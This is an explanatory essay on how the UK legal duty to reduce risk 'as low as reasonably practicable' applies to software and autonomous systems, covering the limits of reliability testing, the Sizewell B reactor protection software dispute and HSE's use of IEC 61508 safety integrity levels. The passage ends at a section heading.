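# Experience applying ALARP to software-intensive and autonomous systems

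## What ALARP asks for and why software makes it hard to show

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work puts people at risk to reduce that risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty applies to coal mines, chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations. Parliament did not limit it to particular technologies, so it also applies to software and self-driving machines used at work. To meet the duty, an organisation compares the cost of a further safety measure with the risk it would remove, and adopts the measure unless the cost is far out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

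For a valve or a pump, engineers can often quantify both sides of that comparison because they have records of how often such parts break. For software they usually can't. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand how many remain or how often they will cause failures. Testing can show that software is reliable enough only when the target is fairly modest. Regulators, armed forces, railways and vehicle makers have spent decades working around this problem. Developers of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable yet built, now face a version of it.

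### The duty and the test

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 protects an employer's own workers, and section 3 protects other people whom the work may affect. Both apply "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator under the Act, treats SFAIRP and ALARP as one test. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors need to distinguish them only when drafting legal documents. The Act sets the goal and lets whoever creates the risk choose the means, which in HSE's view leaves room for new technology.

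Regulators take their definition of "reasonably practicable" from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a personal-injury claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949, before the Act was passed (SHP, *Legislation and proportionality*). The court had to decide whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must make this computation before the accident (Bampton, 2025). Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows, and HSE builds on this remark in *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, its guidance for inspectors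 of hazardous installations.

ALARP is deliberately weighted in favour of safety measures. An ordinary cost-benefit rule favours a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, unless they are grossly disproportionate. HSE gives two examples of spending £1 million. Doing so to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but doing so to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, and it subtracts any savings the measure brings from the cost.

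The courts have given no figure for gross disproportion, and HSE has declined to write a formula, though its inspectors use rules of thumb. In its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards used a similar scale, from 1 or 2 for small risks to at least 10 for those bordering on intolerable. That scale appeared in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note HSE has since withdrawn.

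The multiplier may not last. In *Baker v Quantum* the Supreme Court called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the words of a statute, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* recounts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) took up the point and recommended legislation that would require only what is proportionate. On 13 March 2026 the government backed all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* promises quick changes to guidance, with legislation to follow, and ministers expect to finish the whole programme by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. HSE is separately reviewing its 2001 ALARP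 guidelines for inspectors. A move from gross to plain disproportion would shrink the number by which an operator multiplies the value of a risk reduction, but the operator would still have to know the risk.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It first published this framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other work in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A risk in the top region is intolerable whatever the benefits of the activity, and the operator must change the activity or stop it. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and so small that the cost of reducing them further would probably be grossly disproportionate to the gain. ALARP arguments mostly concern the tolerable region in between, where society puts up with a risk for some benefit, provided that somebody is properly controlling it.

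HSE sets the upper boundary for individual risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both. For major industrial sites, it also regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better and public concern tends to decide such cases first. Even so, placing a hazard in this framework by calculation requires an annual frequency of death, which is sometimes very small.

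### Good practice first, arithmetic last

In most cases inspectors look for relevant good practice rather than a calculation. Relevant good practice means the standards and methods that the regulator accepts as satisfying the duty for a given hazard, and an operator who follows it has normally done enough. Good practice is less demanding than best practice, and HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a stringent standard merely because a few firms have adopted it. But a practice shared by a whole industry may still fall short of the law. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would carry in court: approved codes of practice, which have a special legal status, then regulators' guidance, then other published standards, then unwritten custom.

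When a technology is too new to have good practice of its own, the operator follows whatever good practice does apply and then argues from first principles. ONR reduces the argument to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do it? The operator can answer with reasoned judgement. Formal cost-benefit analysis comes last, for difficult cases, and HSE won't accept it as the sole argument or as a way to avoid existing standards. *Ways of Working* (2025), which the UK Government wrote with the nuclear industry and its regulators, encourages an even simpler approach, with order-of-magnitude estimates instead of detailed analysis and good practice as a complete argument where it is "genuinely relevant".

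An operator who follows good practice need not weigh risk against cost because, on HSE's reasoning, the people who established the practice have already done so. Gordon Hughes, an engineer at the University of Bristol, gave grounds for doubting that they had done so for software. Standards prescribe stricter development methods for more critical programs, but in *Reasonable Design*, Hughes (1999) found no empirical evidence linking the methods to the failure rates of the finished products, and no way of relating the gain in integrity to its cost. From a regulator's standpoint, he wrote, a developer seeking the highest grades has to do almost everything conceivable. ALARP instead requires weighing the reduction in risk against its cost.

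### A worked example

Suppose a machine creates a risk of 0.001 deaths a year. A safety measure costs £300,000 and would remove 90% of the risk for 20 years, preventing 0.001 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.018 deaths. At an illustrative £2 million per life, that benefit is worth £36,000. The measure costs more than eight times as much, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 10, however, any cost up to £360,000 is reasonable, so the operator must buy the measure. Discounting future benefits at the 1.5% a year that HSE uses for safety lowers the limit to about £309,000, which is still more than the measure costs.

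Now suppose the machine's behaviour depends on a program, and the engineers can say only that the starting risk is between 0.00001 and 0.01 deaths a year.

| Starting risk (deaths a year) | Deaths prevented in 20 years | Value at £2 million each | Limit at a factor of 10 | Must the operator spend £300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | £360 | £3,600 | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.0018 | £3,600 | £36,000 | No |
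| 0.001 | 0.018 | £36,000 | £360,000 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | £360,000 | £3.6 million | Yes |

The answer changes at about 0.0008 deaths a year, well inside the range, so the test no longer settles the question. The table also makes the operator's task look easier than it is, because it holds the disproportion factor constant, when in practice the factor also depends on the risk. At the bottom of the range, an inspector might apply a factor of 2 instead of 10, which would cut the limit to £720. At the top, if the whole 0.01 fell on one worker, the risk would be intolerable and cost would no longer be relevant.

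Some decisions are the same anywhere in the range. A measure that costs £500 is always worth taking, and one that costs £5 million exceeds every limit in the table. For the many measures in between, HSE has leaned towards spending. According to its withdrawn note, HSE's inspectors of major hazards expected operators to adopt whatever looked reasonable on its face when uncertainty was large. This makes the party that creates the risk pay for the uncertainty, which seems fair. But it works best when the uncertainty has bounds, because nobody can tell when the operator has done enough without knowing how large the risk might be.

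Accident rates are hard to estimate outside software too. HSE accepts that estimates of accident frequency at hazardous plants may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Keith Miller, a safety engineer, goes much further in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019). He argues that British law doesn't require risk to be quantified at all, and that predicted rates for rare accidents are guesses stated with unjustified precision. His example is a proposal to add an extra brake light in a car's rear window. There are good reasons to expect it to help, but nobody can know by how much until many cars have driven with and without it, and drivers might simply follow more closely. He would replace the prediction with a reasoned argument about each hazard and the controls on it.

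Miller is right that the duty doesn't depend on a calculation, and ONR also describes the test as primarily qualitative. But I don't think his approach removes the difficulty.

An operator who rejects a safety measure must show that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice the measure would involve. This requires an estimate of the risk, even if only a qualitative one.

### Random and systematic failure

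Pumps fail at random as their seals wear and their bearings crack. Nobody can say which pump will fail next, but the records of a thousand pumps give a usable failure rate for another. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are what engineers call systematic. They come from faults in the specification, design or code, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions recur.

A program can still have a meaningful failure rate, but the randomness comes from its inputs. The program mishandles certain inputs, and the rate measures how often they occur in a particular use. A good record in one environment can therefore be poor evidence about another. Hughes cites the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which failed because guidance software carried over from Ariane 4 was exposed to accelerations that the older rocket had not produced.

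Systematic faults also undermine two common engineering methods, redundancy and extrapolation from tests. A second pump protects against the failure of the first, but a second copy of a program fails in the same way at the same time. Hughes notes that a pressure vessel that survives 100 kilograms per square centimetre will also survive 50. A program that handles one input correctly may still fail on a similar one, because digital logic has no equivalent of a lower pressure.

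Mathematicians can instead prove that code matches a formal specification, which rules out a whole class of coding errors. Hughes objects that many of the serious faults arise earlier, when people misunderstand what the system needs to do. Even a flawless proof then shows only that the code matches a mistaken specification.

### How much testing can prove

That leaves testing, whose limits can be calculated. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and testers draw *n* independent demands from the same mix it will meet in use. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, the testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest *p* they can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

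So 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. The same rule holds for a program that runs continuously, with hours in place of tests. Aircraft certifiers use a rate of one in a billion per hour for catastrophic failures. To support that figure, the program would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failing. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years, and nobody could change the code during that time.

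Ricky Butler and George Finelli set out this conclusion in a 1993 paper, *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*. They also ruled out two apparent solutions. Models that extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during debugging don't reach such extreme figures (Hughes later put their useful range at around one in a hundred). Having several separately written versions of a program vote on each output doesn't solve the problem either, because the reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that they do.

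Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to much the same view that year in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, by way of Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people believed beforehand. Hughes gives a formula of this type. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

R(*t*) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

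where *a* and *b* describe the prior belief about the failure rate. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which represents almost no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running for 1,000 more.

The formula also gives a reason to be less pessimistic about modest reliability targets. When *a* = 1, the 95% bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*b* + *t*₀), so *b* acts like a credit of failure-free hours justified by evidence other than testing. If code analysis and experience with a similar product justify a credit of 20,000 hours, then 10,000 hours of failure-free testing support a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours. This is three times tighter than the bound from the tests alone, which is about one in 3,300. For a bound of one in a billion, prior evidence would have to supply nearly all of the 3 billion hours needed, and testing would add almost nothing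 to a belief that nobody had checked.

Rob Ashmore of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues that testing can demonstrate modest failure rates, and that computers have made this easier. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports that, under certain assumptions, 4.61 million passed tests support a claim of one failure in a million demands with 99% confidence. His test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a single core could finish that many in about four hours. Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all within a day.

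The method assumes that the test inputs match real use, that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, and that the testers have an automatic way to recognise a wrong answer. It does not catch errors in the original requirements. Ashmore also acknowledges that it suits software that responds to separate demands, such as a monitor that shuts down a plant. For software that runs continuously, supporting the same claim would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

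He wants even a rough number because of ALARP. He imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low failure rate, which makes C look like the weak point, so the money goes there. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and B fail together at 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, and the operator has spent its safety budget on the wrong part. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to avoid this mistake, and avoiding it is a stronger reason to measure software than any hope of reaching one in a billion.

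### The safety case and the substitutes for a number

No single piece of evidence is enough, so engineers combine several into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators must produce an adequate safety case as a condition of their site licence, and ONR expects it to demonstrate that risks are ALARP. For software, Hughes describes a case that draws on the quality of the development process, realistic testing and analysis of the code. Each can make up for some weakness in the others. For example, testing catches faults that a careful process let through, and code analysis reaches paths that the tests never exercised. How much the combination should raise confidence remains a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors can reach different conclusions about the same case.

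Industries have used different things in place of a failure rate for software. Under the international standard IEC 61508, developers match the rigour of their work to one of four safety integrity levels. In Def Stan 00-56, Britain's Ministry of Defence moved towards asking whether confidence in the evidence was as high as reasonably practicable (ACARP). Other engineers have backed up the software with simpler protection, so that they need to claim less reliability for it, or have rated hazards in a matrix by severity and a substitute for likelihood. Makers of self-driving cars and drones restrict where their machines may operate, and they count miles on the road, which are subject to the same 3/*n* limit.

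## The computer protection system at Sizewell B nuclear power station

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor with a computerised main shutdown system. Its operator, Nuclear Electric, had to convince the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then part of HSE, that the station's risks were ALARP. It needed a failure probability for a program of about 100,000 lines to do this. The argument over that probability began in the late 1980s and continued after the station opened in 1995.

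### Two protection systems

The primary protection system monitors readings such as neutron flux and coolant temperature. If a reading passes a set limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, then starts pumps and operates valves to contain the fault. The logic is not very complicated. Welbourne estimates in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that about 80 conventional logic diagrams can represent it for a reactor of this type.

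*Fallstudie* (Ulbrich, 2024), a university lecture on the system, describes four channels, each with its own sensors and computers, which vote on whether to shut the reactor down. Two votes are enough, so engineers can take one channel out for maintenance and still tolerate a failure in another. The reactor also shuts down if the equipment goes dead.

This design tolerates worn-out components well. But all four channels run the same software, so one fault in the code could disable them all at once. Nuclear Electric therefore added a secondary protection system that uses hard-wired electronics instead of computers. A minister told Parliament that the computers would protect against every fault, and the hard-wired system only against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

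### The licensing dispute

Nuclear Electric could not load fuel until NII had approved the safety case for the whole protection system, according to another ministerial answer in Hansard (1990). The following year, NII published its expectations for the software. Hansard's *Sizewell B* lists three demands: excellence of production, independent design assessment, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

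NII did not ask for a calculated failure rate, because it thought no existing technique could supply one. Instead it used its "special case procedure", which it kept for equipment whose technology makes the usual proofs of integrity impossible. The procedure requires the operator to build a case from several separate lines of evidence. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the final report of an official study group, reports that in 1991 NII's inspectors judged that a probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 10,000 could be claimed for software that met every part of the procedure, but that it was impracticable to demonstrate 1 in 100,000.

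Outsiders doubted even the lower figure. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that HSE's own advisory committee on nuclear installations expected such complex software to contain undetected design faults, and feared that the back-up covered too few of the possible accidents. NII had separately asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the back-up. The company replied that it would meet its legal duty to make the risk ALARP. Six months later the British Computer Society sent NII an open letter. The letter, as reported in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993), called dependence on every item in a 100,000-line program "unsatisfactory" and pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification. A Nuclear Electric manager answered that the safety case didn't depend on the software working perfectly. NII told the society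 that its points raised no safety issue that the inspectorate wasn't already dealing with (Hansard, 1993).

The final safety case required a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000 from the computer system and 1 in 10,000 from the hard-wired one. Ulbrich gives 1 in 10,000 as the target for the four computer channels together, so the final requirement was ten times less strict. NII's method allowed for such a gap. Analysts varied the software's assumed reliability in a model of the whole plant to find the lowest value that kept the risk tolerable. The developers then had to aim to show a higher reliability, to leave a margin for errors of judgement.

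### What the evidence could show

The first line of evidence was how Westinghouse, the supplier, had developed the software. The main benchmark was IEC 880, a 1986 international standard for reactor safety software. Littlewood and colleagues, like Hughes, could find no way to convert the quality of a development process into a failure rate.

Independent reviewers then checked the work. NNC, an engineering firm, reviewed the requirements, specifications and code, while a team at Nuclear Electric checked that the design reflected what the station needed. The Nuclear Electric team was independent of Westinghouse but belonged to the company seeking the licence. Data from Sizewell B suggested that expert review finds faults in code very effectively, though different review methods catch different faults. Reviewers can also notice that a requirement is itself wrong.

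A third firm, TA Consultancy Services, analysed the source code without running it. It used MALPAS, a set of tools from a Ministry of Defence laboratory. These trace the possible paths through a program, find variables that the program reads before setting them, and work out how each output depends on the inputs. Analysts compared the results with the specification one procedure at a time, starting with procedures that call no others. Tools of that generation handled only sequential code, so they were poorly suited to timing problems between processes. Analysts also often had to translate a program before the tools could process it, and could introduce mistakes in doing so.

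A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors even when the source code is correct. Nuclear Electric used MALPAS again to show that the compiled code was equivalent to the source. This check could not detect mistakes in the source itself, because the compiled code would reproduce them.

Only the dynamic tests exercised hardware and software together. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe plans to run them on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates to feed in simulated plant signals. Ulbrich puts the number of randomly generated tests at about 55,000, which would take 190 days of continuous running at roughly five minutes each. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per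 demand*, mention 5,000 simulated demands, run to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. The smaller number may refer to a separate batch.

Either total would be large enough in principle. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000. A single failure in 5,000 tests would raise the 99% bound to about 1.3 in 1,000, above the 1 in 1,000 limit. The engineers could not fix the fault and resume counting, because the corrected program would be a new one and testing would have to restart from zero.

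The tests must also resemble the emergencies the reactor will face. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of emergency, with only six on the rarest kind. If that mix matches real demands, the tests support an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure per demand, with 95% confidence. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to about 1 in 25, because six tests provide so little evidence about it. With 300 extra tests on each of the five kinds, a fairly modest addition, the original bound holds even with an error of that size in any kind's share of demands.

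### What the back-up was worth

Welbourne gives round figures for how reliable a reactor's protection must be. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, and many national regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases to stay below about one in a million per year. So protection against the frequent faults may fail no more than once in 10 million demands.

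At 1 in 1,000, the software alone would miss one of these faults every hundred years. With the back-up behind it, the reactor goes unprotected only when both systems fail on the same demand. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

With ten faults a year, one would then go unprotected every million years, without anyone having to claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 for the software.

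Now suppose that 1% of the primary system's failures have a cause that also disables the back-up, such as a fire or a shared mistake about which readings are dangerous. The combined probability becomes

(0.01 × 10⁻³) + (0.99 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵

This is a hundred times worse, or one unprotected fault in about 10,000 years. The back-up still makes the protection about a hundred times better than the software alone, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To get back to roughly the original figure, the shared cause would have to account for no more than about 1 in 10,000 of the primary system's failures, which is as hard to demonstrate as a very low failure rate for software.

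The calculation also affects what ALARP requires. If external shared causes, such as earthquakes, make both systems fail once in 100,000 demands however good the code is, making the software ten times more reliable reduces the total probability that both fail by less than 1%. Money would then do more good if spent on fire barriers or earthquake protection.

For rare faults that the back-up doesn't cover, protection depends entirely on the software. If such a fault is expected once in 1,000 years and the software fails once in 1,000 demands, the fault will occur without protection once in a million years on average. If the software instead fails once in 100 demands, the back-up has to cover faults as rare as one in 10,000 years to achieve the same rate. The advisory committee's worry about the back-up's coverage was therefore closely tied to its worry about the software.

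A second computer would have been a weaker back-up. Canada's Darlington station has two computerised shutdown systems, written by different methods in different languages. Welbourne understood that its operators claimed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each and treated them as independent, which gives 1 in 100 million for the pair. Littlewood and colleagues rejected such high claims. Their rule of thumb was that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten, which would give Darlington about 1 in 100,000. They thought a back-up needed to be extremely simple, and possibly hard-wired, for anyone to be confident that it was free of some kinds of design fault.

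### ALARP and expert judgement

The advisory committee set up the study group in March 1995, a month after Sizewell B first supplied power. Bev Littlewood chaired it. Its members included an engineer from Nuclear Electric, and an NII inspector attended as an observer. The group called applying ALARP to software "problematic - perhaps because it is so difficult". Nobody could measure how much a better programming method reduced the risk, so NII relied on accepted good practice and engineering judgement to decide what was reasonably practicable.

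The group separated the work that makes software reliable from the work that shows it to be reliable. ALARP applies to the first kind because better development reduces risk. Another year of analysis that finds no faults doesn't make the reactor safer, but it gives better grounds for confidence in its safety. As people then understood the law, ALARP didn't determine how much of this second kind of work an operator had to do, so the operator and regulator negotiated it. The group wanted official guidance to include confidence in the criteria for an adequate safety case.

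The group expected expert judgement to remain a large part of software assessment. It worried that assessors whose conclusions rest partly on opinion may find it harder to resist pressure, which makes independence more important. Cost also subtly influenced operators, who adopted cheap safety features with little debate but were tempted to argue that ALARP didn't require expensive ones. The group considered Sizewell B very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that NII accepted. Welbourne cites 250 person-years for the assessment, and Ulbrich estimates that Westinghouse had already spent about as much.

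### Whether the number was measured or judged

The safety case assessors, including NII, weighed the development process, the code analysis and the dynamic tests together and agreed that the software met its target of 1 in 1,000. Critics wanted more confidence in the same figure, through direct measurement in tests whose mix of simulated emergencies statistically matched real operation.

NII argued in its defence that no form of dynamic testing was yet proven enough to establish a reliability figure, so the assessment had to rely mainly on qualitative evidence. The margin built into the target also allowed for error. The study group found no objective principle for deciding between the two sides, but it recommended that future safety cases include a measurement of reliability.

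The critics seem to have had the better argument. At five minutes each, 4,600 tests take about 16 days to run, which is very little compared with 250 person-years. Building a realistic mix of emergencies and checking every result would have taken far more work than running the tests, but the project already had a test rig.

Later writers treat the figure more like a measurement. Ashmore notes that engineers produced numerical estimates of the software's reliability in the 1990s, and Bishop and Povyakalo present the 5,000 demands as support for the claim. The study group's account of what the assessors relied on deserves more weight, because the group wrote soon after the decision and people from both the operator and the regulator took part. NII probably accepted a judgement supported by test results.

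Operating experience since then can't settle the matter. The station had been open for 30 years and was still running when ONR (2025) reviewed its safety. Even if the protection system had met ten genuine demands in each of those years, with no failures, the 300 successes would support a claim of only about one failure per 100 demands.

### Two lines of evidence today

ONR, NII's successor, made the Sizewell B approach a general rule. When a nuclear site depends heavily on software for safety, the operator must demonstrate "production excellence", which covers how the supplier specified, wrote and checked the software. The operator must also provide independent confidence-building measures, which examine the finished product separately. The effort on both must match the reliability the operator claims. Where reliability data don't exist, ONR also expects a review of comparable precedents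 and, for complex items, assessment by an independent third party.

EDF Energy, which now runs Sizewell B, applies this approach to smaller devices that it buys ready-made (EDF Energy, 2024). Its engineers first assess the manufacturer's process against criteria based on IEC 61508. If they find gaps, they prescribe compensating work, such as extra module tests. They then choose independent measures from a list that includes maintenance records, commissioning tests, evidence from earlier use, static analysis and black-box testing. Choosing from a list keeps the work proportionate for a minor device, though someone still has to judge how many measures are enough.

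ONR included statistical testing, alongside static analysis, among the confidence-building activities for the main protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. The measurement that critics wanted at Sizewell B has therefore become part of the expected evidence. The older methods also remain in use, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will use MALPAS there for the largest formal proof yet attempted with it.

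## IEC 61508 as the Health and Safety Executive's test for programmable safety systems

The assessment at Sizewell B took 250 person-years. A firm that installs a computer to shut down a chemical reactor can't put that much work into assessing it, and HSE can't send a team of software specialists to every factory. HSE needed a test that inspectors could apply across most of industry. Since about 2000 that test has been IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body, publishes the standard, and no British law requires anyone to follow it.

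### From HSE's guidelines to an international standard

HSE issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry* in 1981 and full guidelines on "programmable electronic systems" in 1987. *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, by an HSE engineer, Jones, describes how inspectors used the guidelines. They compared a company's system with the recommended approach, and if they found something dangerous they might suggest a remedy from the guidelines. The company could choose another, equally effective remedy. If it did nothing, HSE could take enforcement action because the danger remained, whether or not the company had followed the guidelines. Jones called the guidelines "a" code of good practice rather than "the" code, and attributed no legal weight to them.

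HSE was also collecting accident reports. About half of the first fifty or so involved software, and only a tenth came from faults in computer hardware. A later analysis of 34 control-system failures traced 44% to the specification, 21% to changes made after commissioning and 15% to design and implementation. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, conceded that the sample was too small to prove much statistically, but other studies of software had also found that most faults began in the specification.

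In one of HSE's cases, a computer controlling a chemical reactor was specified to leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred. It was also supposed to increase the cooling water just after catalyst was added. A fault arose between those two steps, so the water stayed low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The program had done what its specification required, and *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) attributes the accident to the specification and the hazard analysis behind it.

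Companies that used the 1987 guidelines wanted a standard for all industries, and HSE staff played a large part in writing it. Wilson of HSE and Black of BP recalled that the hardest disputes were legal rather than technical, because countries regulate risk differently and some delegates feared that the standard would apply to existing plants. The drafters therefore left out any target for acceptable risk. HSE uses the standard to judge reasonable practicability, but the standard does not define the term. It mentions ALARP only in an "informative" part, which is not binding, because French and German law use other principles.

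### What HSE asks for

In a paper quoted in The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011), HSE's board set a policy of using IEC 61508 as a reference standard for deciding whether a programmable safety system was as safe as reasonably practicable. How far each division relied on it would depend on whether an industry had its own standard.

The chemical industry has its own standard, IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants. Operators of major-hazard sites must send HSE a safety report, and HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells inspectors how to assess the sections on control systems. The guidance recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. An operator may use a different standard, but must justify the choice unless HSE already recognises that standard. If an operator can't show that its control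 systems are suitable, inspectors may require it to apply the relevant parts of IEC 61511 to the existing plant. Inspectors elsewhere in HSE may use other benchmarks, according to HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)*.

Outsiders have described this policy in opposite ways. Felix Redmill of Newcastle University, who ran courses on the standard, told a 2002 seminar that HSE "does not demand use of this standard" and gives no particular credit for it. He was answering a complaint, reported in Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002), that some inspectors were treating the standard as a de facto regulation. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist at Bielefeld University, wrote on an engineers' mailing list that HSE "requires in effect" that makers of commercial safety software outside medicine, defence and civil aviation be able to show compliance (Ladkin, 2018,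 in *Collected stopgap measures*). Sherwood (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures*, replied that "in effect" was the escape clause.

Redmill was right that the standard is optional in law, but HSE's guidance contradicts him on whether following it earns credit. If a chemical site documents that its maintenance follows IEC 61511, HSE accepts that part of the demonstration as made. A site that works some other way has to argue its case from the beginning, which few firms would choose to do after an accident. *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that HSE has used conformity as a "touchstone" in deciding whether to take enforcement action when someone is harmed. The evidence for this is mainly what HSE officers have told Ladkin and other specialists.

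### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 stages, from first concept to disposal (Ladkin, 2008, *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*). Engineers first list the ways the equipment could become dangerous and estimate how severe and how frequent each would be. If the resulting risk is higher than the tolerable risk, they add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, or reduce the risk by other means. The safety function may also fail, so they give it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which covers a tenfold range of failure probability.

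| SIL | Failures on demand, for functions that act only when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Failure-free test demands needed to reach the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,000 |
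| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, applies the 3/*n* rule at 95% confidence to the less demanding end of each band. The 1 in 1,000 that Nuclear Electric finally claimed for the software at Sizewell B lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The equipment supplier MTL introduced its customers to the standard with the example of a pressure vessel in a weekly batch process. If the pressure rises too far, a safety function dumps the contents into another vessel. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary control system lets the pressure run away once in ten years, that a mechanical relief valve then fails to open one time in 100, and that one rupture in five kills the operator. Without the safety function, the frequency of death is

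0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year

If the company's target for this hazard is one death in a million years, the safety function may fail on no more than 0.000001 / 0.0002 = 0.005 of demands, or 1 in 200, which falls in SIL 2.

The required SIL depends heavily on the inputs. If the relief valve sticks one time in 10, the function needs SIL 3. If the company accepts one death in 100,000 years, SIL 1 is enough. Because the standard sets no target, two companies with identical vessels could follow it faithfully and build to different levels.

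Meeting the target makes the risk tolerable, but the operator must still ask whether a further reduction is reasonably practicable. Cutting the failure probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 would prevent 0.0002 × 0.0045 = 0.0000009 deaths a year, or 0.000018 over 20 years. At £2 million a life, that reduction is worth £36, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the most the operator need spend to £360. Hardly any engineering change costs that little, so the operator can stop there, provided that the function actually fails only once in 200 demands.

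### Hardware by calculation, software by method

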